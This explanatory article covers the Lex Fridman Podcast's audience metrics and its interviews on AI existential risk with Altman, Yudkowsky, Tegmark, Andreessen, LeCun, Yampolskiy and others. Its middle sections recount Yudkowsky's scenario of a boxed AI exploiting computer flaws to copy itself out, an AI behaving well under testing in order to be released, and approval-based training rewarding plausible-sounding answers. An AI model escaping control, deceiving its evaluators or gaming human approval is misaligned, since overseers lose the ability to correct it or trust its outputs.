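# The Lex Fridman Podcast's Reach and Influence on Public Debate about AI

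## What the podcast is and how many people it reaches

The Lex Fridman Podcast is an interview show in which the computer scientist Lex Fridman usually talks with a single guest for several hours. He publishes the conversations largely unedited, as video and audio. The show began in 2018 as the Artificial Intelligence Podcast. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it had a general audience in the millions. In the months that followed, both the head of OpenAI and some of the industry's harshest critics came on to talk about AI risk, a term that covers harms ranging from job loss to human extinction.

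Some terms recur in those interviews. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

### History and format

Fridman moved from Russia to the United States at about eleven. He earned a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Drexel University in 2014 and a year later joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he studied how people behave in partly automated cars and still holds a research post. CJR's *The Idiot* (2025), Maddy Crowell's profile of Fridman in the Columbia Journalism Review, dates the podcast's start to April 2018. Pod Engine's *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a page from a podcast analytics company, lists a first episode on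 26 August 2018, so the audio feed seems to have started slightly later, and the earliest interviews probably went out as video first.

The show stayed small for about a year. In 2019, Fridman was lead author of an MIT study of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes while a human supervises. The study found that drivers stayed attentive while using Autopilot, which conflicted with earlier research on how people behave around automation. Fridman released it without peer review. Missy Cummings, a Duke University professor who advised the US road safety regulator, called the study "deeply flawed" and criticized its method and small sample. The AI researcher Anima Anandkumar said Fridman should have sought peer review before press coverage. The paper later disappeared from MIT's website.

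Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had an obvious commercial interest in the finding and praised it. He invited Fridman to Tesla's headquarters for an interview, which became the show's eighteenth episode. The interview was short and highly technical, but CJR credits it with raising Fridman's viewership from the thousands into the millions and giving him access to Silicon Valley. Jack Dorsey of Twitter, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI later appeared on the show.

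Fridman dropped "Artificial Intelligence" from the podcast's title in 2020, when the guest list had already begun to extend beyond the subject. *Lexicap*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's collection of machine-made transcripts of the show, lists the first five guests as the physicist Max Tegmark, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, the psychologist Steven Pinker and two pioneers of machine learning, Yoshua Bengio and Vladimir Vapnik. By the episodes numbered in the 60s, the list includes the historian Stephen Kotkin on Stalin, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Paul Krugman. Politicians came later, among them Benjamin Netanyahu in 2023, Donald Trump shortly before the 2024 election, and Volodymyr Zelensky and Narendra Modi in 2025. Episode 500, in August 2026, featured the mixed martial arts champion Khabib Nurmagomedov.

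AI is now a minority subject on the podcast. Rephonic's *Lex Fridman Podcast* page and Pod Engine, another podcast database, together list the last eleven numbered episodes up to 17 September 2026. Two have AI in the title: one with Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and one with the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson. The other nine cover subjects such as Vikings, Byzantium, the American Civil War, particle physics, guitarists and video software. Because people who subscribe today are choosing a show mostly about other subjects, its total subscriber count may overstate the audience for an argument about AI.

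The podcast's format has changed much less than its guest list. Episodes usually last two to four hours, according to *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a guide from the influencer marketing trade site NetInfluencer. Fridman wears a black suit and often opens with a very basic question. He seldom interrupts or contradicts his guests, which critics of the show dislike.

### Subscribers since 2023

The best-documented audience figure is the number of subscribers to Fridman's YouTube channel. NetInfluencer put it at 2.63 million in early 2023, around the time of the first big AI-risk interviews, and the Boston Globe reported 3.6 million in February 2024. A saved copy of the YouTube page for Fridman's interview *Sam Altman* (2023) shows the channel's count as of 25 July 2025 or earlier. The online encyclopedia entry *Lex Fridman* covers the end of 2025, and the profile *Lex Fridman* by CreatorDB, a company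 that collects statistics on online creators, covers 2026.

| Date | YouTube subscribers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 2.63 million | NetInfluencer |
| February 2024 | 3.6 million | Boston Globe |
| By 25 July 2025 | 4.69 million | Fridman's YouTube page |
| 7 December 2025 | 4.88 million | *Lex Fridman* |
| 8 December 2025 | "close to five million" | CJR |
| 28 May 2026 | 4.99 million | CreatorDB |
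| 8 October 2026 | 5.06 million | CreatorDB |
| 1 December 2026 | 5.08 million | CreatorDB |

The channel therefore passed five million in mid-2026, but its growth has slowed considerably. It gained nearly a million subscribers between early 2023 and February 2024, but only about 200,000 in the year to December 2026. (CreatorDB reports a gain of just 40,000 over the last 365 days, which can't be right if the December 2025 figure is correct. It reports the same gain for the last 90 days.) Lower output may partly explain the slowdown. Fridman released 69 numbered episodes in about 15 months after the Altman interview of March 2023, and 66 in the following 26 months.

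It is unclear how much of the podcast's fast growth in 2023 came from its AI interviews. Public interest in AI was soaring, but Netanyahu, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Jeff Bezos and Musk also appeared on the show in that period, and the subscriber counts were taken too far apart in time to link the growth to particular guests.

### The disputed total of views

Published totals for the channel's views differ by more than a hundred million. Pod Engine gives 859,558,991 in a snapshot labelled 15 September 2025. The encyclopedia entry gives 855 million, with an update date of 7 December 2025. On 8 December 2025, CJR wrote that people had seen Fridman's videos "close to a billion" times.

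The two lower figures nearly agree, but the December total is smaller than the September one, and a running total should not shrink. Either one of the dates is wrong, or the count fell because some videos were removed from the channel. The gap of about 145 million between 855 million and a billion is harder to explain. CJR may have rounded up generously. It may also have counted more than one channel, because the episode notes for the *Lex Fridman Podcast* on Apple Podcasts link to a separate YouTube channel for short clips, whose views are not included in the main channel's total. No published source confirms either explanation. The figure of about 860 million is safer to use for the main channel because it is a specific count of that channel's views.

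The channel's 860 million views work out to just under 1.8 million for each of the roughly 480 episodes Fridman had released by September 2025. The true average is somewhat lower because the total includes views of other videos, such as a film of a day in Fridman's life, which had 2.2 million views when CJR looked.

### What each number counts

None of these figures measures the number of people reached. A YouTube subscriber is an account that follows the channel for free, whether or not anyone uses it to watch an episode. CJR writes that Fridman has more subscribers than the Washington Post, but does not say whether it means the newspaper's paying readers or its YouTube followers.

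A follower is the same thing on Spotify. The company began displaying follower counts early in 2024, and that March The Podglomerate, a podcast marketing firm, copied the counts for the top 50 shows in each of 17 categories into a spreadsheet. Fridman was about twentieth on the list, with 1.5 million followers. Joe Rogan's general interview show was first with 14.5 million, while neuroscientist Andrew Huberman's had 3 million and the New York Times's *The Daily* had 2.6 million. This is the most reliable Spotify figure for Fridman's show because it came from Spotify itself, but it is now more than two and a half years old.

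In Tubefilter's *Joe Rogan has 14.5 million Spotify followers* (2024), a Spotify representative says that a show's follower count represents neither its total audience nor the performance of an episode. The same article mentions the political podcast *Chapo Trap House*, which had only 127,000 Spotify followers but took in a six-digit sum every month from paying supporters. Fridman, by contrast, has a huge free following but only 416 paid subscribers on a little-used account with Patreon, the service through which fans pay creators.

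A view is one counted play of a video. It may cover only a small part of the episode, and a person who returns to finish an episode may be counted more than once. The Altman interview, for example, lasts well over two hours, and its chapter on AI safety starts 23 minutes in and runs for about 20 minutes. A viewer who leaves after 15 minutes adds one to the view count but hears none of that chapter. Comparisons between shows depend on how much of an episode people watch, which view counts don't measure.

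Downloads are the traditional measure of an audio podcast's reach. A download records that an app fetched the audio file, but many apps fetch new episodes automatically, so some files are never played. For this reason, the advertising industry's measurement standard separates downloads from listeners. Podnews' *Joe Rogan* listed them as two measures when the French hosting company Audiomeans gained certification. Fridman's download numbers are not public.

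Chart ranks are relative, so they can move without any change in the show's audience. They also differ between platforms. Spotify ranks shows by the number of unique listeners who play at least two minutes, according to Particle News' *Rogan tops Spotify, Apple and YouTube's 2025 podcast charts*, and two minutes is about one percent of a typical Fridman episode. On Apple's US charts, the show ranked first in technology and 85th overall in January 2023, according to NetInfluencer. Rephonic displayed much lower technology ranks in August 2026 (51st in Italy, 67th in Sweden and 91st in Norway), but these were for a listing that it described as 19 days old and that already held 200 episodes. The show had apparently moved to a new feed, so these ranks are a poor measure of its whole audience.

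Pod Engine reports that the podcast has 82,993 ratings on Spotify and 12,209 on Apple's US store, and notes that ratings count only the people who leave one. The podcast had 1.5 million Spotify followers in 2024, or about 18 for every Spotify rating.

These figures can't meaningfully be added together, because one person who subscribes on YouTube, follows on Spotify, plays an episode on both and leaves a rating would be counted five times. CreatorDB does something similar when it adds Fridman's followers on YouTube, Instagram (1.25 million) and TikTok (709,000) to get a total of seven million. Totals across different shows have the same problem. Hill notes in *14.5M to 1k across 758 shows* that the shows on the Podglomerate's list have about 192 million followers in total, but that these are not 192 million different people, because many listeners follow several shows.

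No audited figure for the podcast's listeners appears to be public, and some of the estimates in circulation are poor. Choppity, a company that sells video-editing software, has two pages on the show. One, *Lex Fridman Podcast*, gives an "estimated" 3.1 million Spotify followers and 4.9 million YouTube subscribers, while the other gives 3.2 million and 4.5 million. If both sets of figures were measurements, Fridman would have lost Spotify followers while gaining 400,000 YouTube subscribers, which is possible but unlikely. NetInfluencer's early-2023 estimate of 1.2 to 2.2 million listens per episode, across YouTube and the main audio apps, is at least believable in size. However, the site does not explain its method, and the estimate is of listens rather than individual listeners.

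### How far the audience varies by guest

For the AI debate, view counts for individual episodes are more informative than any channel total. In early 2023, NetInfluencer put a typical episode at 500,000 to 2 million YouTube views. By then, the interview with Rogan (episode 300) had over 8 million, and the one with the musician Ye, formerly Kanye West, had over 4 million.

The 25 March 2023 interview with Altman, the head of the company that made ChatGPT, is one of these outliers, with 6,652,756 views by late July 2025. Five days after it, Fridman released a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), a page on the video-summary site Glasp, lists 1.8 million views for that episode. The count is undated and may be out of date, since Glasp's *Sam Altman* (2023) lists 6.2 million views for the Altman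 interview, fewer than YouTube does. By Glasp's counts, the Altman interview had more than three times as many views as the Yudkowsky episode. Yudkowsky's total is still near the top of the show's normal range, so the difference has more to do with Altman's fame than with a lack of interest in Yudkowsky's warning.

These two episodes also show that the channel's subscriber count is only loosely related to an episode's audience. Altman's episode had about two million more views than the channel had subscribers when YouTube displayed that count, so many of its views came from non-subscribers or repeat viewers. Yudkowsky's had fewer views than the channel had subscribers even at the start of 2023, so many of those subscribers must have skipped it. An estimate of how many people heard a particular argument on the show therefore has to start from figures for the episode, but there are none for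 most of the audio audience.

### Who listens

Reliable information about the listeners is scarce. The analytics companies sell demographic profiles of the show, but Rephonic describes its own as "predictive", meaning that a model produced them. CreatorDB's October 2026 page describes the audience as heavily male, professional and mostly American, with India and Britain next. That fits the subject matter and may well be true, but it deserves no more weight than a guess, because the page cites no survey, is partly AI-written, and wrongly reports that Fridman interviewed Vladimir Putin in February 2024. Fridman's guest that month was Tucker Carlson, who had interviewed Putin.

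Elizabeth Lopatto wrote in The Verge in 2023 that the show "has a following among the tech elite". The guest list makes this plausible, since people who run large technology companies regularly agree to interviews that last hours. Nobody has published a count of these listeners, but a few thousand of them could matter more than a million casual viewers to the show's influence on AI policy or on the companies themselves.

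## What listeners heard about AI risk in 2023 and since

The podcast covered AI risk well before ChatGPT. Tegmark, the first guest, had long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. Karpathy's episode list also includes Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, on the long-term future of AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on superintelligence. In spring 2023, Fridman released three interviews in under three weeks that brought the argument to a much larger audience.

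### Spring 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, publishes an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| 25 March | Fridman releases episode 367, with Altman |
| 29 March | Time publishes an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite, worldwide halt |
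| 30 March | Fridman releases episode 368, with Yudkowsky |
| 13 April | Fridman releases episode 371, with Tegmark |

The release dates are slightly misleading, because Fridman and Altman must have spoken around 20 March, before the open letter. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*, Fridman remarks that GPT-4 has been out for six days. Altman was therefore responding to Yudkowsky's general position and not to the letter's demand for a pause. Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in Time that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

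### Yudkowsky's argument

The Yudkowsky episode lasts three hours and 23 minutes. According to the timestamps on the podcast's page for episode #368, about 95 of those minutes cover alignment and how artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with a broad, human-like range of abilities) might kill people. The rest covers topics including GPT-4, consciousness, aliens, ego, mortality and love.

Yudkowsky thought people could probably solve alignment if they had decades in which to try an idea, see it fail and try another, as scientists usually do. He worried that a badly aligned superintelligence would kill its makers the first time, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. So the first attempt to align a system powerful enough to do this, which he calls the "first critical try", has to succeed.

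Researchers can practice on weaker systems, but Yudkowsky doubted that the lessons would carry over to much stronger ones. A weak system may behave well because it can't do anything else, while a much stronger one could produce the same test results because it has worked out that people are testing it and that good behavior will get it released.

Yudkowsky objected to the idea of solving alignment by having AI systems do the research, because of how people train such systems. People approve some answers and reject others, which usually rewards the truth when they can check an answer but otherwise teaches the system to produce answers that sound right. A more capable system gets better at doing so. He thought alignment proposals were very hard to check, since human experts already disagree about which of their own ideas would work.

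Some readers on LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded, were not convinced by this step. One pointed out that an AI asked for the cube root of 148,877 can win approval only by answering 53, because anyone can check the answer by multiplying. Another thought Yudkowsky was contradicting himself by holding that humans could solve alignment but couldn't recognize a solution. A third replied that humans working without AI could take their time and would not have to guard against a collaborator that might be deceiving them. This defense seems fair, but it makes the argument depend on how fast AI improves as well as on how hard it is to check an answer.

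To explain how an AI might escape, Yudkowsky asked Fridman to put himself in its place. In the imagined scenario, Fridman is shut in a box on a planet of aliens who are slower and less intelligent than he is. He is connected to their internet and wants to change something about their world. An alien takes so long to finish a sentence, from his point of view, that he would do better to find a flaw in their computers and copy himself through it than to persuade them to let him out. By the time they notice, he has been at work for what feels to him like years. A goal that differs from the aliens' and a large advantage in speed are enough for this to happen, even if Fridman bears them no malice.

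Yudkowsky also admitted that GPT-4 had surprised him. He had expected general intelligence to need another discovery on the scale of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Instead, OpenAI had apparently given much the same design far more computing power and produced something he found hard to classify. He worried that GPT-5 might be more clearly general, and that turning back would be harder once businesses depended on it.

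### Fridman's objections and the reaction on LessWrong

In his most substantial objection, Fridman suggested that language models might pick up something deeply human from the enormous quantity of human writing they learn from. Yudkowsky replied that the writing would give an alien a good idea of what humans are like inside, but that a system trained to predict human text does not become human as a result. He compared such a system to an actress playing a part.

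At other points Fridman asked for a more concrete account, particularly of how an AI would kill people. He also wondered whether the change might be sudden and welcome, like kissing a frog and getting a prince. But he often moved on before Yudkowsky had finished, and the box exercise went especially badly. Yudkowsky kept trying to get him to answer as the prisoner, while Fridman drifted to other questions.

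LessWrong readers already knew the arguments, so they mostly judged the interview as public communication. Several were pleased that Yudkowsky had been given so much time, and one expected the episode to bring in more new users than the Time article. They thought parts of the interview failed because Fridman changed the subject just as important points were taking shape and Yudkowsky assumed too much prior knowledge.

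The most useful criticism came from a reader who said that Yudkowsky had never properly explained why an AI with a harmless goal would come into conflict with people. The standard explanation is that a capable AI has reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both make almost any goal easier to achieve. Without this explanation, a newcomer has to assume that something strange must happen before an AI turns dangerous.

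The forum's regulars were not typical listeners, but one commenter who followed the podcast and was new to the site gives some idea of how outsiders heard the argument. The commenter found the box story useful for picturing a large gap in intelligence, but thought it assumed that the AI would be alien. If the AI has learned everything from humans, the commenter argued, it is more like a brilliant human in a box in a human world, who would probably not want to kill everyone. Fridman had raised much the same doubt, and Yudkowsky's reply evidently had not settled it for this listener.

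### Altman's answer and Tegmark's pause

Listeners had already heard Altman respond to the same warning. Fridman summarized it as the view that AI will likely kill all humans because it is almost impossible to keep a superintelligence aligned. Altman said there was "some chance of that" and that people would put too little effort into solving the problem if they didn't treat it as real. When Fridman asked for the strongest case for this view, Altman recommended one of Yudkowsky's blog posts, which he called well reasoned although he disagreed with much of it.

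Altman also said that nobody had found a way to align a very powerful system. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. He said this worked at the current scale and mainly made the model more useful. Yudkowsky thought this kind of training, based on human approval, would fail once people could no longer judge the answers.

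The two men differed on how to proceed. Altman planned to release imperfect systems early, "while the stakes are low", let the public find the faults, and fix them. He argued that much of the early safety theory predated large language models and had not been updated to account for them. He was "very afraid" of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in a very short time, perhaps days. He thought it safest to start soon and go slowly, because a slow takeoff would be harder to arrange later. Fridman had also picked an early start, before Altman answered.

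People can learn from gradual release only if they survive the failures. Altman seemed to accept this when he spoke of limiting the number of situations that people must get right on the first try. He did not explain how to avoid the last such situation, which is the one that concerns Yudkowsky. For the near term, Altman was more worried about disinformation and economic shocks, neither of which requires superintelligence. He pointed out that nobody would know if language models were already steering the conversation on Twitter.

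Tegmark came on two weeks after Yudkowsky with a more hopeful message and a specific request. Madhav's *Summary*, a listener's notes on the episode posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, records his argument that safety research was falling behind AI development and that only a coordinated pause could give it time to catch up. (The notes also say that Tegmark recorded the interview hours before the open letter appeared. That is probably wrong, because they mention AutoGPT, a program that came out on 30 March.)

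Tegmark answered the worry about rival companies and countries by saying they were in a "suicide race", not an arms race, because an uncontrolled AI would be bad for whoever built it. He thought enough public pressure could make governments see this. He also said developers had already abandoned precautions by teaching AI systems to write code, connecting them to the internet and letting them interact with one another. He expected progress to speed up because existing models were so inefficient that small improvements in design might bring large gains. He noted that people built airplanes long before they could build a machine that flies like a bird.

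Tegmark's main technical proposal addressed the checking problem. He wanted AI systems to come with mathematical proofs that they would behave as intended. Finding such a proof is hard, but a simple program can check one, so people could discard any system that failed the check without having to trust it. The note-taker found the idea too vague to be useful at that stage. People would also still have to state exactly what "behave as intended" means, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

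### The case against alarm

Fridman released an interview with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen on 22 June 2023 (listing for Lex Fridman Podcast *#386*, 2023). The episode's page links to Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World", published about two weeks earlier. In the essay, Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that AI is code that people own and control and has no wants of its own.

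Andreessen also attacked the people giving the warnings. According to TwinMind's *Marc Andreessen*, a machine-made summary of the episode, he called scientists' record of moral judgment about technology "catastrophically bad" and predicted "extraordinary damage" from the policies they wanted. He raised the prospect of airstrikes on data centers, the most extreme measure in Yudkowsky's article. This was a reasonable challenge to the remedy, and neither Altman nor Tegmark had made it. It was a weaker answer to the argument about risk, because the man in the box needs only a goal and some skill, and a program can have both without being alive. Tegmark, too, worried more about harm as a side effect than about harmful intent.

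Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more detailed case in episode 416, released in March 2024. Three months later, in episode 431, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that AI would almost certainly destroy civilization eventually. Koçak, Puranam and Truong, who teach at business schools, set out the two arguments premise by premise in *Why They Disagree* (2026).

LeCun expected superintelligence to emerge gradually, giving people time to correct mistakes. He said that countermeasures have followed technical breakthroughs throughout history. He argued that an AI built to manipulate people would have to get past each person's own AI assistant, which would work like a spam filter and be at least as smart as the attacker. He also expected no company or system to stay far ahead for long, because advances spread quickly through the industry.

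Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said control would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a hundred years or more, and nobody has written complex software that reliable. Mathematical verification can bring near certainty but never complete certainty, he argued, especially for a system that rewrites itself. Such a system could also store parts of its code elsewhere, where no guarantee would cover them. He added that people can recover from ordinary security failures but not from extinction.

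Yampolskiy and LeCun could both be right about much of this. Disaster may be unlikely even if nobody can guarantee permanent safety, and LeCun never promised a guarantee. Koçak and colleagues trace the dispute to whether progress will be gradual enough for safety work to keep up, whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from a serious failure, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to failures that nobody survives. The question of recovery matters most, because Yampolskiy's perfect software is unnecessary if people can recover from every failure. But LeCun's historical examples offer little reassurance if a single failure can be final, since people survived all of them.

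### What guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree*, first released in 2025 and revised in September 2026, is the most complete study of what the podcast's guests have said about AI risk. It covers episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, but leaves out what Fridman himself said. Language models summarized each guest's statements about AI's risks and effects, then broke the summaries into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

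The process produced 1,943 conclusions. Of the 209 about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Guests were more optimistic about jobs, with 66 optimistic conclusions and 36 pessimistic ones. Pessimistic conclusions generally had slightly more premises than optimistic ones, perhaps because guests felt that pessimistic views needed more explanation.

Koçak and colleagues sorted premises into five types. They also used the models to supply unstated premises that a guest's argument needed, and about three-quarters of conclusions depended on at least one of these. They then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82 percent of these, the two conclusions could not both be true. For each such pair, they used the models to look for "root" disagreements, meaning those that settling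 another point would not resolve.

| Type of premise | Example from LeCun or Yampolskiy | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will block manipulation by other AIs | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
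| Evaluative | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | Permanent control amounts to a perpetual safety machine | about 5.5% | about 4% |

Causes and forecasts make up two-thirds of the root disagreements. Current facts are involved only about half as often as they would be if guests disagreed equally about everything they brought up, in which case the last two columns would match. The optimists and pessimists mostly accept the same picture of present-day AI and want the same outcome. The dispute over jobs is even more about forecasts, which account for nearly half of its root disagreements. Arguments over AI companions differ because guests also disagree about what counts as a real relationship, but that part of the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

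This finding fits an earlier project in which Josh Rosenberg and colleagues had opposing experts debate AI risk for months and also found little conflict over values. Koçak and colleagues conclude that evidence and research could narrow many of the disagreements. That is plausible for disagreements about the speed of AI progress, but much less so for those about whether humanity could recover from losing control of AI, because the decisive test would be an actual loss of control.

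The counts don't measure what the audience heard, because they give each conclusion the same weight whether the guest spent an hour or two minutes on it, and whether the episode had six million views or a small fraction of that. A remark from 2019 also counts as much as one from 2026. Most of the paired speakers never debated each other, so the study can't show which disagreements a few clarifying questions would have resolved.

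The human checks also covered only part of the study. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 extracted arguments, accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. But they worked from the models' summaries, so they would have missed anything the models left out or distorted when summarizing. The models also assigned the labels behind the table's last column.

### The AI episodes since 2024

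Later AI interviews spent less time on extinction. Altman returned in March 2024, and the title of *Transcript for Sam Altman* lists OpenAI's products, its boardroom crisis and Elon Musk. The transcript opens with Altman predicting that computing power will become "the currency of the future". When Fridman asked about losing control of AGI, Altman said it was not his top worry at the time.

Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went into more detail that November. He distinguished the danger of people misusing AI to cause mass casualties from that of AI acting on its own, and explained the safety rules that Anthropic applies as its models become more capable. Andreessen's second appearance, in January 2025, was mainly about politics and business. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*, Fridman begins by asking what the best possible next year or two would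 look like for the technology industry.

The heads of Google's AI work both took AI risk seriously but discussed it only briefly. In June 2025 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the underlying risk fairly high and said he trusted humanity to deal with it. A month later Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind declined to put a number on the chance of catastrophe, saying nobody could estimate it that precisely. He said only that it was above zero and probably not negligible. Most of his interview was about science, simulation and video games.

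In early 2026 the machine-learning researchers Sebastian Raschka and Nathan Lambert joined Fridman for a long review of the state of AI. The episode's title lists language models, coding, China, agents and chips, but not safety. The interviews with Huang and Heinemeier Hansson, neither of whom works on AI safety, came after the period that Koçak and colleagues studied. Yampolskiy, who appeared in June 2024, seems to have been the last guest Fridman invited mainly to argue that AI could destroy humanity.

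## How the interviews test claims, and what is known about their effect

Fridman rarely contradicts his guests, which helps him book people who avoid reporters. Siobhan McHugh, a podcast scholar at the University of Wollongong, told CJR that powerful people agree to appear because they can present the sides of themselves they want to highlight. Their presence brings in more listeners, she said, which makes the next invitation more attractive. Donald Trump told Fridman on the show that platforms like his were "getting very big numbers" while television was perhaps becoming less significant.

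Technology executives have another reason to accept Fridman's invitations. In a 2024 Bloomberg article excerpted by Talking Biz News, Ellen Huet wrote that the industry wanted to "go direct", or spread its talking points without journalists, whom some executives consider adversarial. Andreessen's venture firm had tried this in 2021 with its own media site, Future.com, which lasted about a year. Fridman can offer executives an audience they don't have to build themselves. Lopatto, in The Verge, called him a "softball interviewer".

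### Critics and defenders

Critics mainly object that false statements reach millions of people unchallenged. Nathan J. Robinson, who edits the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, told CJR that interviewers have a moral duty to know their subject and confront guests who say false things, because listeners won't necessarily recognize propaganda. In CJR's own examples, which are political, Fridman was silent when Netanyahu defended Israeli settlements in the West Bank and nodded along when Kennedy said the CIA was the world's biggest funder of journalism.

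Fridman rarely objects to a guest's claim, and when he did so from memory in his interview with Trump, he added an error of his own. Trump called Kamala Harris a communist, and Fridman said that he and many listeners disagreed. Trump changed the word to "Marxist", Fridman replied that her father was the Marxist, and the conversation moved on. The New Yorker spoke to her father and found that this was also false.

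Fridman says he is not a journalist, and his defenders think the format has a different purpose from journalism. Bhaskar Sunkara, president of The Nation, told CJR that people reveal a lot about their worldviews when they talk at length on their own terms. He sees as much value in this as in a hostile interview, and trusts listeners not to "be convinced by the last person they listen to". Two MIT scientists have also praised Fridman. The computational biologist Manolis Kellis called him a listener with no agenda, and the physicist Frank Wilczek said he helps people understand science. All three men have been guests, so they may be inclined to like the format.

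The critics' political examples mostly involve claims that a reporter could check. But on AI risk, Koçak and colleagues found that the guests' deepest disagreements are about causes and forecasts. Nobody can fact-check a prediction that superintelligence will arrive gradually, but a prepared interviewer can still notice a missing step in the argument and ask about it without being hostile.

### How Fridman questioned Altman

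Fridman asks the heads of AI companies hard questions. In his second interview with Altman, in March 2024, he remarks that whoever builds AGI first will get a lot of power, then asks, "Do you trust yourself with that much power?" (Lex Fridman Podcast transcript). He also included the question in the clip that opens the episode.

Fridman's follow-up questions are weaker, as the first Altman interview shows. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he began that episode by warning that people stand "on the precipice of fundamental societal transformation". But when Altman defended releasing imperfect systems "while the stakes are low", Fridman didn't press him on the weakest point of that claim, which is how OpenAI would know when the stakes were no longer low and what it would do then.

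But the relaxed conversation also produced Altman's admissions about extinction and the unsolved problem of alignment. Altman heads a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. He might have said the same to a hostile reporter, but he would have had more reason to be guarded.

Sunkara's defense works best if listeners hear several guests and compare them. In the next episode, Yudkowsky made the challenge that was missing from Altman's interview, but that episode drew far fewer views. Many people who heard Altman's claim on the show therefore probably never heard the reply there.

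### Public awareness since 2022

The best series of surveys on whether Americans connect AI with extinction comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that wants more people to do so. The group asks people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts them as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, online by the end of August 2026, gives the results so far. The right-hand column below adds the main AI interviews that Fridman released between surveys.

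| Survey | Share naming AI | AI interviews since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | |
| April 2023 | 12% | Altman, Yudkowsky, possibly Tegmark |
| April 2024 | 15% | Andreessen, LeCun, Altman again |
| December 2025 | 24% | Yampolskiy, Amodei, Pichai, Hassabis |
| By end of August 2026 | 34% | Raschka and Lambert, Huang |

The last two surveys had 300 participants each, and the April 2023 figure comes from 350 people. With 300 people, chance can easily move a result of 34 percent by five points in either direction. The rise between April 2023 and April 2024 could be noise, but the later rises are probably real.

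The Existential Risk Observatory calls its method rough. Some participants don't take the questions seriously or contradict themselves, and the group doesn't consider the 34 percent figure very meaningful by itself. When it posted the December 2025 result on LessWrong, a reader objected that people may know about AI risk but think three other dangers are more likely. The group agreed but doubted that this mattered much, because few people worry about three other causes of extinction.

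The wording of a poll question matters a great deal, because far more people agree that extinction from AI is a concern when a pollster suggests it than bring it up themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

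### Could the podcast have caused the rise?

The podcast is unlikely to be the main cause of the rise in awareness, given the timing. Awareness rose while Fridman was releasing his most alarming interviews, but ChatGPT, GPT-4, the open letter and Yudkowsky's Time article all appeared in the same few months. The Existential Risk Observatory suggested that news coverage of ChatGPT explained the increase, and at least 80 percent of its April 2023 participants knew of the chatbot. (The Observatory's summary describes the rise from 6.9 to 12.3 percent as growth of 178 percent, but 12.3 is 178 percent of 6.9, so the growth is 78 percent.) The fastest recent rise came in 2026, when Fridman's guests were saying little about extinction. The Observatory attributes it to faster AI progress and the widely reported incidents of AI systems going rogue that summer.

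The first Altman interview and the Yudkowsky episode also have too few recorded views to explain most of the rise directly. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so a rise of 27 percentage points would be about 70 million people if it held for the whole population. The two episodes together have about 8.5 million recorded views. Even if each view came from a different American adult who changed their mind, which is far from true, that would be about three percent of adults. Audio listeners, viewers of short clips and people who heard the arguments secondhand would add to this, but nobody has measured any of these groups.

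Comparing listeners with non-listeners would not show whether the podcast changes opinions about AI, because people choose what they listen to. Someone who plays a three-hour interview with Yudkowsky may already be worried about AI. Researchers could test the effect better by randomly assigning people to watch either that interview or one on another subject, then asking for their views on AI weeks later. No one seems to have done this with Fridman's show.

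### Experiments with articles, videos and a talk

Researchers have run simpler experiments with other media. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes the Observatory's first, in which 500 American and Dutch participants, split into ten groups of 50, each read an article or watched a video about AI risk. Afterward, an average of 40 percent of each group either named AI as a possible cause of human extinction for the first time or ranked it higher than before. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. The videos, which included one by the YouTube star PewDiePie, had a larger effect than the articles.

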